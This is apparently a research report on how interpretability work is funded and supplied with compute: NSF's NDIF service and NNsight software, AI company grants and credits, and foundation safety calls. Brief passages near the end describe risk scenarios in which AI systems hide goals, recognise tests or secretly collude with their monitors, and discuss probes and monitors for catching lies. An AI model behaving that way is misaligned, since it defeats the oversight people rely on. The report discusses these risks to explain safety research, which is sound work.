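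### The reasons given for the award

Three public documents explain the award: its abstract, NSF's press release, and Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*.

All three emphasize access most. According to the abstract, experiments inside the largest models need more computing than a single institution can practically provide, and commercial systems are not set up for them. NSF promised US researchers a capability that academia did not have. Northeastern used the word "democratize" in its headline, and Arjun Guha, one of the project's leaders, said that the hardware was too expensive for most laboratories.

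Scientific curiosity is nearly as prominent. Bau told Northeastern's news service that nobody understands what these systems learn from their data or what algorithms they use, and he called the basis of "synthetic cognition" one of the greatest mysteries facing scientists. The abstract describes understanding how the systems work as an emerging science.

NSF's press release has the most about social impact. Its first sentence lists AI's long-term effects on society among the research topics, and Dilma DaSilva, then acting head of NSF's computing directorate, spoke of transparency and accountability. Northeastern used medicine as its example. Byron Wallace, another project leader, said that doctors need to know what information a model's output relies on before using it in patient care.

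Safety receives little emphasis in these documents. The abstract lists it alongside the capabilities, limitations and robustness of AI systems and their effects on society. It appears in the final paragraph of NSF's press release, where the programme director connected NDIF to the White House's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Northeastern's provost, David Madigan, said that understanding AI was necessary before it could do good safely. None of the three documents discusses the risks behind Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, which were that an AI system might hide its goals or escape human control.

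The abstract is probably the best guide to why NSF made the award, since press officers write announcements for a wider public and the reviews are confidential. The abstract's case for building a national service depends mainly on the argument about access, and would be almost the same without the mention of safety.

### Federal and private money for the same laboratory

NSF's agreement with Northeastern began in May 2024. That same month, Open Philanthropy made its largest disclosed grant to Bau's group, about $548,000 a year for two years. NSF's planned funding is $9 million over four years, or $2.25 million a year, about four times Open Philanthropy's annual amount.

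Open Philanthropy's $548,000 grant to Bau's group could not have paid for a national service. At the specialist cloud firms' September 2026 prices, it would rent between 18 and 31 H100 GPUs for a year, with nothing left for engineers to run them or staff to train users. NSF could support a software team and a training programme for four years, and it was already funding a supercomputing centre that could host the models. The private funders in this field had no such centre. Open Philanthropy could have paid to rent equivalent capacity, but the grant would have had to be several times larger.

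In return, NSF required Northeastern to build a service for other people to use, and could withhold later instalments if the work fell behind. An interpretability laboratory that accepts these terms must spend much of its time on software engineering, user support and teaching.

Open Philanthropy could support research that was poorly suited to a federal award. It funded one postdoctoral position at Northeastern, for Sam Marks, without asking the university to build anything. Its April 2022 round included researchers in Israel and Canada, whereas only US institutions could apply to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It could also fund a project because it was relevant to a speculative risk, without first persuading a panel of specialists. Bau's larger grants had only a one-line purpose, so the group could change direction as the field developed.

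Open Philanthropy's money also came before NSF's. Northeastern's project page for NDIF lists six earlier papers from Bau's laboratory, including work on how language models store facts. Five appeared in 2023 or 2024, after Open Philanthropy's first awards to Bau, and Yonatan Belinkov, who shared one of those awards, co-authored four. Some of the work may have begun before the grants, but Open Philanthropy probably helped fund the research on which NSF's reviewers judged the laboratory.

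NSF's record shows no private contribution to the NDIF award, but public and private money both supported work on NNsight, the software library that Northeastern had promised NSF.

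## What the National Deep Inference Fabric built, 2024 to 2026

To find out which models interpretability researchers were studying, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF at Northeastern, recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then.

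### How far research lagged behind the models

The papers came from the 411 references of a 2024 review of how language models work internally. The team left out surveys, tutorials, software reports and anything from before 2019. It also left out papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers, the design nearly all language models use. For each of the remaining 184 papers, it looked up the MMLU score of the largest model studied on two public leaderboards and averaged the scores when both listed one.

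Some models, mostly relatives of Google's early language model BERT, had no score, so the team gave each one the score of the model nearest in size. This is crude, but it probably matters little for the 60.6%, since models this small score close to chance. A second comparison uses model size instead of test scores. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the papers. By 2024, the ratio had risen to 10.3.

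The choice of papers is a bigger weakness. A review cites work that explains a method well, so its citations are not a random sample of the field and may favour small, clean examples. The survey also can't show why researchers picked small models. Someone who wants to trace a circuit weight by weight has good scientific reasons to start with GPT-2, which others have already studied closely. Papers also come out months after the experiments, so some researchers may have had no better open model when they began. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that a lack of capable models explains part of the gap, and suggest only that engineering and infrastructure may contribute too.

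The hardware requirements make that suggestion plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a researcher needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100s to load the model. Servers usually hold eight, so the researcher also needs a second server and software to split the model between them. Renting eleven H100s for a year costs about $190,000 to $333,000 at the specialist cloud firms' September 2026 prices. The typical academic can use four GPUs at a time, which is too few to load the model. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights.

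### One loaded copy for many users

A group that rents eleven H100s to run its own copy of Llama 3.1 405B will leave them idle most of the time, because an experiment may take a few seconds and the researcher then spends an hour looking at the result. Ten groups would need 110 H100s to run separate copies, but only eleven to share one, though each group would sometimes have to wait its turn.

Ordinary research computing centres assign whole machines, or parts of them, to one user for a fixed period, and each user loads a model and runs the experiment instead of sharing a model with others. On Delta, the Illinois cluster that supplies NDIF's computing, ACCESS lists an average wait of 4.8 hours over 30 days for a node with eight H200s, Nvidia's larger-memory successor to the H100. The longest wait was 74 hours, and the average job ran for 1.7 hours.

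NDIF keeps a model loaded and runs researchers' experiments on it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may last only a fraction of a second. Researchers therefore need a way to describe an experiment separately from the machine that runs it, so that they can write it on a laptop and the server can insert it into a model that other people are also using.

### What happens to an experiment

One example in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of", and replaces the layer 5 activations for the last token of "Louvre" with those for the last token of "Colosseum". The model's answer to the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". So the activations at that layer and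 position contain information about the landmark that the model later uses to name the city.

The researcher begins by loading a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and sizes of all the layers but none of the weights, so it fits easily on a laptop. The researcher then writes the experiment in a marked block of Python code, where one line copies the activations and another saves the model's output. The code runs on NDIF if the researcher adds `remote=True`, and otherwise on the researcher's own machine.

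When Python reached the lines inside the block, the 2024 version of NNsight recorded them as an intervention graph, a plan of operations to carry out later. The idea builds on the computation graph, a standard way to represent a neural network as values *V*, operations *A*, and arrows *E* that link each value to the operations that use it and each operation to the value it produces. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph with its own values *V′* and operations *A′*.

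Two kinds of arrow join the graphs. A getter runs from a value in the model to an operation in the edit, so the getters form a subset of *V × A′*. A setter runs from a value in the edit back to an operation in the model, so the setters form a subset of *V′ × A*. In the Louvre example, a getter carries the output of layer 5 into the copying step, and a setter passes the altered output to the next layer.

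The joined graph must not contain a loop. For every getter and setter in an edit, the value being read must not depend on the operation where the edit writes. Inside the edit, the operation that does the reading must not depend on the value being written out. A researcher can therefore copy activations from layer 10 into layer 15, but not into layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. Copying them into layer 5 takes two runs, saving the layer 10 activations in the first and inserting them in the second.

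NNsight can check the edit before sending it, using placeholder data with the right dimensions but no real numbers. This catches simple errors, such as trying to change the 5,000th neuron in a layer of 4,096. NNsight then converts the graph to JSON text, which users can also store and share. Another group can rerun the experiment from the saved file without rebuilding the original computing set-up.

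NDIF's front-end server passes the request to the right model. If the model is too big for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of it and receives the whole graph. The model processes the prompts as usual until it reaches layer 5. The server then gathers that layer's activations from the separate GPUs, applies the edit, splits the result again and lets the model continue. Afterwards the server removes the connections between the edit and the model.

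The server returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`. It deletes the others as soon as no later step uses them. In the Louvre experiment, it could send back a single word instead of the activations from every layer.

Researchers can also put several runs in one request, called a session. One published example trains a probe on Llama 3.1 405B. The server runs the model many times, adjusts the probe after each batch, and returns the probe's weights. The researcher does not have to download the activations or rejoin the queue for each batch.

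### Sharing a model safely

Co-tenancy means running several users' experiments on the same loaded model. In 2021 Anthropic described Garçon, an internal tool that let its researchers run any code inside a model on a remote cluster. On a shared model, one user's code could overwrite the weights, and the next user would unknowingly study a damaged model. It could also read another user's data or fill up the memory. Each Garçon user therefore needed a separate copy of the model, which an AI company can afford much more easily than a university.

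The intervention graph offered a way around this by letting users send a list of operations instead of a program. NDIF applied the operations without permanently changing the shared model. If an experiment involved the weights, the user worked on a copy of them. Users also needed permission from the model's developer, because NNsight gets the meta version from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models and where developers such as Meta control who can download them.

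At that stage, users took turns running experiments on a shared model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 users sending short requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Sharing the loaded weights saved memory, but each experiment still needed its own run through the model. The team planned to combine different users' prompts into one run.

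In June 2025 NDIF released an early version of NNsight 0.5 and said that users could now run any code inside the experiment block. According to NNsight's current developer guide, the software extracts the user's code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads the output of layer 5, the thread pauses until the model has computed it, then continues with the actual values. Ordinary Python conditions also work, so a researcher can have the server change a later layer only if an earlier one passes some threshold.

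The no-loop rule still applies in a different form. Code must request layers in the order the model runs them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 gets stuck, because layer 2 has already finished. Version 0.5.16 of NNsight (2026) sends the user's source code to the server, partly so the laptop and the server can run different versions of Python.

The new design is easier to use, but it weakens the original argument for safe sharing, which was that users sent a restricted graph rather than arbitrary code. Users now send something much closer to arbitrary code, so safety depends on how well NDIF's server confines each program.

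### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF with that of a dedicated machine with four H100s, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. They timed loading each model and then patching its activations on a batch of 32 sentences, in which the model has to work out which of two people was given something. They repeated each measurement 128 times.

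| OPT model size | Loading, dedicated machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, dedicated machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 s | 0.41 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 s | 0.36 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 billion | 5.97 s | 0.37 s | 0.43 s | 0.77 s |
| 66 billion | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |

NDIF was slower at patching at every model size, because the request and the result had to travel over a network. It saved time only on loading. For the 66-billion-weight model, loading and one batch of patching took 25.6 seconds on the dedicated machine and 3.2 seconds on NDIF. According to the paper, NDIF becomes faster overall at 3 billion weights, but in the table it is already faster at 1.3 billion, taking 1.04 seconds compared with 1.31 on the dedicated machine.

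However, a researcher with a dedicated machine only has to load the model once. With the largest OPT model, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start but takes 0.85 seconds longer on every batch, so the dedicated machine is ahead after about 28 batches. With Llama 3.1 70B, which takes 44 seconds to load, the dedicated machine is ahead after about 114 batches by the same calculation. For long series of experiments on a model that fits on their own GPUs, researchers would do better to use those GPUs.

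These differences are small compared with the hours a researcher may wait for a large machine. The test did not include that wait, a busy NDIF queue, or a model too big for the dedicated machine. A group without the necessary GPUs often could not realistically run the experiment without NDIF.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers on their own computers. Petals users can share a model safely because their code stays on their own machines. But to change an activation, a user has to download it, edit it and send it back before the model can continue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU and connected to it at about 60 megabytes a second. The two systems ran an unmodified model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it made the change and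 calculated the result on the server.

This was a fair test of the two designs, but not of Petals running on its usual network of volunteers. Petals' developers built it mainly to run models, while NDIF's developers designed NDIF for the task on which it did better.

When researchers run NNsight on their own machines, it is about as fast as three other interpretability libraries. Its patching times for Llama 3.1 8B were within about 5% of theirs. The team recommended choosing between the libraries based on features and ease of use.

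### The service since its launch

In December 2024 NDIF began offering trial access to its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, inviting researchers to apply for free use in return for help testing the system. In February 2025 it added versions of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It added them for ARBOR, an open collaboration on reasoning models between Bau's laboratory and Martin Wattenberg's at Harvard. Both laboratories had Open Philanthropy grants.

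In September 2025 NDIF advertised a pilot of "hot-swapping", which let users request models that the service had not already loaded. NDIF aimed to offer any model on Hugging Face. Researchers could also request checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to see when a particular circuit first appears. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now lists loading models and checkpoints on request as part of the service. Its examples include the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell as well as language models.

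NDIF now runs on Delta, not on DeltaAI, which NCSA named as the host in 2024. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. NCSA lists eight H200 nodes and 100 four-GPU A40 nodes for all of Delta, so NDIF uses a small part of the cluster.

Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the node's eight have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Llama 3.1 405B fits on this node with 318 gigabytes to spare. An A40 node has 192 gigabytes, enough for Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up 140 gigabytes.

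The H200 node cannot hold every large model at once. NDIF labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", which presumably means they are loaded and ready to use. It labels Llama 3.1 405B and the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 "warm", which presumably means they need some time to load. R1 takes 671 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so it would not fit on the node alongside Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher who wants to use one may have to wait for someone else to finish with the other.

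In October 2025 NDIF opened a public test version of Workbench, a website for running experiments on its models without writing code. It could help linguists, doctors or students who have questions about a model but don't program. NDIF's team also runs workshops and publishes tutorials, including one that goes through the main figures of a recent interpretability paper. The team demonstrated its tools at the regional interpretability workshop at Northeastern in August 2025, which more than 200 people registered for or attended.

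NDIF has a small staff. Besides Bau and four other professors, it lists a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and an outreach manager. The engineering jobs are among the clearest things the NSF award made possible.

### Who uses it

Anyone can download NNsight and run it on their own hardware, but NDIF offers free computing only to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They sign in through CILogon, a service that uses university accounts. The server software is also open, and a European group has used it to set up its own copy of the service.

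NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and 1,200 members of its online discussion group. Another version of its website lists over 100 universities and laboratories and 1,000 citations. The paper count overstates use of the shared GPUs. NDIF maintains software that searches for papers "citing or using" either NDIF or NNsight, so the total can include papers by researchers who ran NNsight on their own machines or only mentioned it.

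Users study a fairly broad range of topics. A 2026 conference abstract from Northeastern, *NDIF*, lists studies of how models represent the same concept in different languages, process sentences, and reason about what other people believe. It presents the service to neuroscientists as a way to do experiments they cannot do on a brain, such as switching off one small part and recording everything else. The federal government also treats NDIF as general scientific equipment. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a review of the national programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, includes NDIF among its examples.

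It is harder to tell whether NDIF has narrowed the gap its builders measured. The 2026 abstract still relies on the survey of 184 papers, which dates from the year NDIF started. It reports a 40% gap in MMLU performance between commonly studied models and the best ones, which differs from the 40% score in the original paper. A new survey of papers from 2025 and 2026 would be a better test, especially if it included researchers' reasons for choosing their models.

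### Closed models and other limits

NDIF cannot give researchers access to the internals of closed models such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini without permission from the companies that own them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think a company could adopt the same system without giving away its model's weights.

In July 2024 Bau presented NDIF as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders cannot examine, and open models, which developers cannot recall after release. After Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion, people used it to produce child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to withdraw the copies. With a service like NDIF, a company could let outsiders study a model's activations and still keep control of the model. Bau imagined a network of providers, some with strong protection for closed weights, and saw the NSF-funded service as a pilot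 for it. By 2026 the service still offered only open models.

One proposed protection was a download limit low enough that stealing a very large model would take many months or years, even with all users' bandwidth combined. For a theft of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to take a year, the limit would have to be about 26 kilobytes a second across all users, which is less than the roughly 33 kilobytes needed for a single token's activations at one layer of that model. Researchers could still run experiments that return a word or a score, like the Louvre example, but they could not download activations in bulk.

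Bulk work is difficult on the existing service too. To train a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a researcher would need about 33 terabytes of activations for each layer. Training the autoencoder on the server would avoid the download, but it would occupy the model for a long time while other people waited. Groups that train large dictionaries of features will probably still need their own GPU allocation.

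Open-weight models are also becoming too large for NDIF's hardware. Bau noted in 2024 that a model with a trillion weights needs several terabytes of GPU memory to run efficiently at two bytes per weight. NDIF's 32 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes in total, half of it on the older A40s. At one byte per weight, such a model would need about one terabyte. That just fits on the H200 node but leaves little room for activations, and the lower precision can slightly change the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

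## AI company grants, credits and donated compute, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, which offered $10 million to outside researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. The budget was slightly larger than the $9 million NSF later awarded for NDIF, but it covered the whole field of alignment. Most other company support open to academics is smaller and comes as model credits or donated compute.

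### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs. The $75,000 for computing and research would rent between two and four H100s for a year at the specialist cloud firms' September 2026 prices. Applicants needed no previous work on alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

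OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. It worried that training models with human feedback, as companies do, stops working when people can no longer judge the output, such as a million lines of complicated code. Interpretability was one of three research directions the call described in detail. The others were how a strong model generalises from a weaker supervisor's training, and how AI could help people check other AI systems' work.

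The call's example of useful interpretability was a lie detector for AI. This goal, which a probe might be enough to meet, is narrower than the one Chris Olah set in the brief for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and did not announce how they divided the cost. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. If the comment is right, OpenAI paid at most $5 million.

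OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of winners, so outsiders have to look for them in papers' acknowledgements. One such paper is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), from Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's group at Harvard. The researchers trained probes on the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot to read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the estimates beside the conversation and let users change them, which steered the chatbot's answers. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to "low", and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The study covered one model and a small, highly educated group of users, and the researchers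 trained the probes on synthetic conversations.

OpenAI's grant supported one of the paper's authors, who had a Harvard fellowship as well. Open Philanthropy and two other charitable funders also supported the project. Its subject closely matches that of Open Philanthropy's January 2024 grant to the same group. But Viégas and Wattenberg published a paper in 2023 on dashboards that would show a system's model of its user, so the idea came before both the OpenAI call and the Open Philanthropy grant. The money probably helped the group build and test it.

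OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. How much of the $10 million researchers received is not public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists the Fast Grants as a 2023 programme and mentions no later round. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviewed the safety field with funding from Coefficient Giving, found no named successor to the team, though OpenAI still had an interpretability group. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI has since committed $7.5 million to the British-led Alignment Project and said it would not influence which projects receive funding.

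### Research credits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give researchers free API access to their models. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's application page, Anthropic's help centre, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. The size of Anthropic's safety credit comes from the Future of Life Institute.

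| Programme | Credit | Who can apply | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Responsible use of AI, its risks or its effects on society |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, sometimes more | Safety and alignment researchers | AI safety and alignment |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 per project | Any researcher | Scientific research |
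| Gemini Academic Program | No stated amount | Academic staff and PhD students in supported countries | Any, with some preferred areas |

All four programmes provide access to a model's outputs but not its activations. OpenAI's programme nevertheless lists interpretability as a topic, including how models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. For these questions, the credits are mainly useful for supporting white-box work on another model.

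According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI reviews applications for credits once a quarter, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks. A researcher who just misses a review may wait four months for $1,000 in credits. A researcher who changes university cannot transfer the credits and must apply again.

AI for Science, Anthropic's most generous programme, does not require applicants to work on safety. Anthropic judges projects on scientific merit, potential impact and feasibility, and screens them for biological misuse. The current maximum award is more than double the $20,000 over six months listed on an older help page, and a biologist can receive up to 50 times the usual credit for a safety researcher. Computer science is among the eligible fields, so an interpretability group could apply, but it would have to justify its project on scientific grounds.

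Google's preferred areas include tests of factuality and safety, robotics, and scientific discovery, but not interpretability. The company's page used to suggest that researchers fine-tune Gemini models and examine "logprobs", which show how likely the model rated each possible next token. Logprobs can help a researcher distinguish a confident answer from a near guess, but they don't show how the model reached it. A June 2026 version of the page, copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), mentions neither fine-tuning nor logprobs, though Google may have edited the page without withdrawing the features.

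Some safety researchers have had more access than this. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes giving selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) invited safety researchers to try unreleased models, including o3-mini, through its API, but only for safety research. OpenAI could read their prompts and end their access. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. A university group cannot plan a four-year PhD around these arrangements, which are for a few selected people.

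### What credits can buy: labels for features

Interpretability researchers mainly use credits to label the features of sparse autoencoders. They collect passages of text that strongly activate a feature and mark the words where it is most active. They then send the passages to a language model and ask for a short description of the feature, such as "names of cities in Texas". To test the description, they give it to a model with new passages, ask the model to predict where the feature will be active, and compare the prediction with the real activations. The labelling model only reads and writes text, so a closed model can label the features of an open one.

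The cost is the number of features, times the tokens needed for each label, times the price of a token. Suppose a group has a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature it sends ten passages of 150 tokens, and the instructions and answer take another 500, so each label uses 2,000 tokens. API prices differ greatly between models, and companies usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the calculation is:

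65,536 features × 2,000 tokens × $1 per million tokens = $131

Adding a test of the same length for every label doubles this to $262. OpenAI's $1,000 would cover three layers with tests, or seven without. Labelling all 32 layers of the model would cost about $4,200 without tests, and labelling a dictionary with 16 million features, like the one OpenAI researchers trained for GPT-4, would cost $32,000.

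The cost therefore depends heavily on the labelling model. With a model that costs $10 per million tokens, labelling even the single layer costs $1,311, which is more than OpenAI's whole credit. Groups can save money by labelling only the features that appear in the circuit they are studying, or by running an open-weight model on their own GPUs.

Small credits are thus useful, but only late in a project, after a group has collected the activations and trained the dictionary.

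### Donated and allocated computing

Cloud credits are more useful for those earlier steps because researchers can use them to rent GPUs and load any open-weight model. Google has offered up to $5,000 in cloud credits to faculty, postdocs and researchers at nonprofit laboratories, and up to $1,000 to PhD students. The programme is open to every academic field, so applicants need not work on safety. Applicants submit a research proposal and a cost estimate, and Google's *Application guidelines* give a review time of six to eight weeks.

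At Microsoft's and Amazon's September 2026 prices, $5,000 would rent one H100 for 19 to 30 days, and a student's $1,000 would rent one for four to six days. That is enough for a set of probes or a small circuit study, but not for training dictionaries across a large model.

Google also offers larger amounts through competitions. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, a 2026 call from the university's institute for human-centred AI, offered researchers up to $100,000 in credits, which at the same prices would run one H100 for 12 to 20 months. Google's 2026 awards for machine learning research combine an unrestricted gift of $25,000 to $100,000 with free time on TPUs, its own AI processors, according to *Call for Proposals 2026 Google Awards for ML Research and Education*, a laboratory's summary. The gift is mainly meant for students or faculty, so the awards help cover a group's two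 largest expenses, people and processors. Some foundations also provide computing alongside their grants.

The US government has a broader programme, the National AI Research Resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. Researchers apply for time on public supercomputers or for cloud computing and model access that the companies donate. NSF mentions NDIF in its two-year review of the pilot, but that alone does not show that the pilot gave NDIF any hardware beyond its share of Delta.

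A few nonprofits share their processors with safety researchers. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco runs a GPU cluster for them, and FAR AI, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, provided the computing for *InterpBench* (2024). This benchmark is a set of small networks trained to contain known circuits, so that researchers can check whether their methods find the right ones. Three of its authors had grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the charity AI Safety Support, and they did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Researchers without a university post may find this route easier than a federal allocation, but they have to persuade a safety nonprofit that their project merits the computing time.

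Companies' most valuable contribution to interpretability research may be the models themselves. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek and Meta as having released the weights of their frontier models, while Google and xAI had released the weights of weaker models. In 2024, Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which saved academic groups the cost of training their own. These releases appear in no grant database and are hard to value in dollars. They also influence which models researchers study, because a group with little compute has a strong reason to choose a model that already has trained autoencoders.

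### Company control over outside research

A company that supplies both the model and the credits can decide who studies the model and on what terms. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute judged external reviews of companies' risk evaluations to be "far from independent". That criticism concerns safety testing, but the terms for academic credits make researchers similarly dependent on the company.

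Google grants and removes credits at its own discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic hold researchers to their ordinary usage policies, even in safety work. Anthropic's science programme makes no exception for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and the company acts when an account's rate of violations passes a threshold. Researchers whom OpenAI suspends can appeal only to OpenAI. To test whether a probe catches dangerous requests better than a commercial model that reads the same text, a group has to send that model thousands of dangerous requests, and it could lose its account halfway through the study. None of this shows that a company has cut off a researcher over an unwelcome result, but a cautious group may avoid such studies anyway.

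Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a different arrangement, which the company tried in the spring of 2026. Three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, designed their own studies of how people use Claude, and each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Their contracts let them publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, details that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. The accuracy review leaves some room for argument, because a company and its critics can disagree about what is accurate.

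The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and nobody could check the categories against the original text. Anthropic paid for the analysis and manually reviewed every category before sharing it. It changed or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why.

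The pilot covered usage data and gave no access to Claude's activations. Outside researchers who work more closely with Anthropic don't usually get that access either. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research, including mechanistic interpretability, for four months with the company's mentors. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and it tells applicants that they will mainly use open-source models and public APIs. More than 40% of the first cohort later took full-time jobs at the company, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.

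Companies have practical reasons for these limits. Anthropic says it could not sustain a free programme with so many users if it also had to offer unreleased models or exemptions from its rules. It reserves unreleased models for a few partners who test them before launch. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and institutions to prevent fraud. In the usage-data pilot, Anthropic found that protecting privacy made the work slow and expensive, and it plans to expand cautiously.

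Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to users' conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold activations, since researchers could supply their own prompts. The stronger objections to sharing activations are that they might reveal trade secrets or help someone copy the model, and that a secure service would take engineers' time. A service like the one Bau proposed in 2024 would reduce the risk of copying, but a company would still have to decide which researchers to admit or leave that choice to someone else.

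## Foundations attach safety conditions to interpretability grants, 2025 to 2026

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked interpretability researchers to explain how their results would make AI systems safer. In early 2025 it also asked many of them to compare their methods with black-box methods. Schmidt Sciences set a similar condition in 2026, in a programme that funded only research on deceptive behaviour.

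### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, more than twice the total of its April 2022 round. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A professor could request API credits or cloud time alone, funding for a project lasting six months to two years, or the start-up costs of a new laboratory. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It described the round as partly a test of demand for safety funding and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

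The call listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred the eight it was especially eager to fund. It marked three with a dagger to indicate a high bar, and advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid these. One of the three was the design of new language models that are easier to understand from the start. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the areas, says that this idea had attracted more intellectual interest than its prospects justified, and that staff might not be able to tell a useful proposal from a misguided one.

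The two risk scenarios behind the list lead to different kinds of interpretability work. Researchers can use existing models to study the first, in which AI agents of roughly human ability acquire unintended goals. For example, they might deliberately produce a misbehaving model and test whether a probe detects it. In the second, AI systems become far more capable than people. Safety methods that rely on a person or a weaker model catching mistakes could then fail, because the system might recognise a test or secretly cooperate with its monitor. Open Philanthropy thought this problem required fundamental research on predicting how a model will act in new situations, possibly by making its internal structure easier to understand.

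Most of the interpretability work came under the heading "model transparency", which had seven areas. Only one, applications of white-box techniques, had a star. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use what they already knew about model internals for practical tasks such as steering a model, removing dangerous knowledge from it, or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Every project had to include the strongest available white-box and black-box methods for its task, and researchers could also combine the two.

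A related starred area, listed under another heading, was estimating how often a model will do something very rare. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including one of those inputs, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would receive one about once a day. Researchers hope to estimate the probability from patterns in the model's activations, without first observing the behaviour.

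Activation monitoring, which mainly means using probes to catch bad behaviour while a model is running, was not starred. Open Philanthropy also required a strong baseline here. Researchers with plenty of labelled examples had to compare the probe with a model fine-tuned on them as a classifier. If they had few, a model prompted to look for the behaviour might be enough. A probe that did worse than the baseline could still be useful. For example, if a text-reading monitor catches 90 lies out of 100 and a probe catches 80, including six that the monitor missed, together they catch 96, though they may also raise more false alarms.

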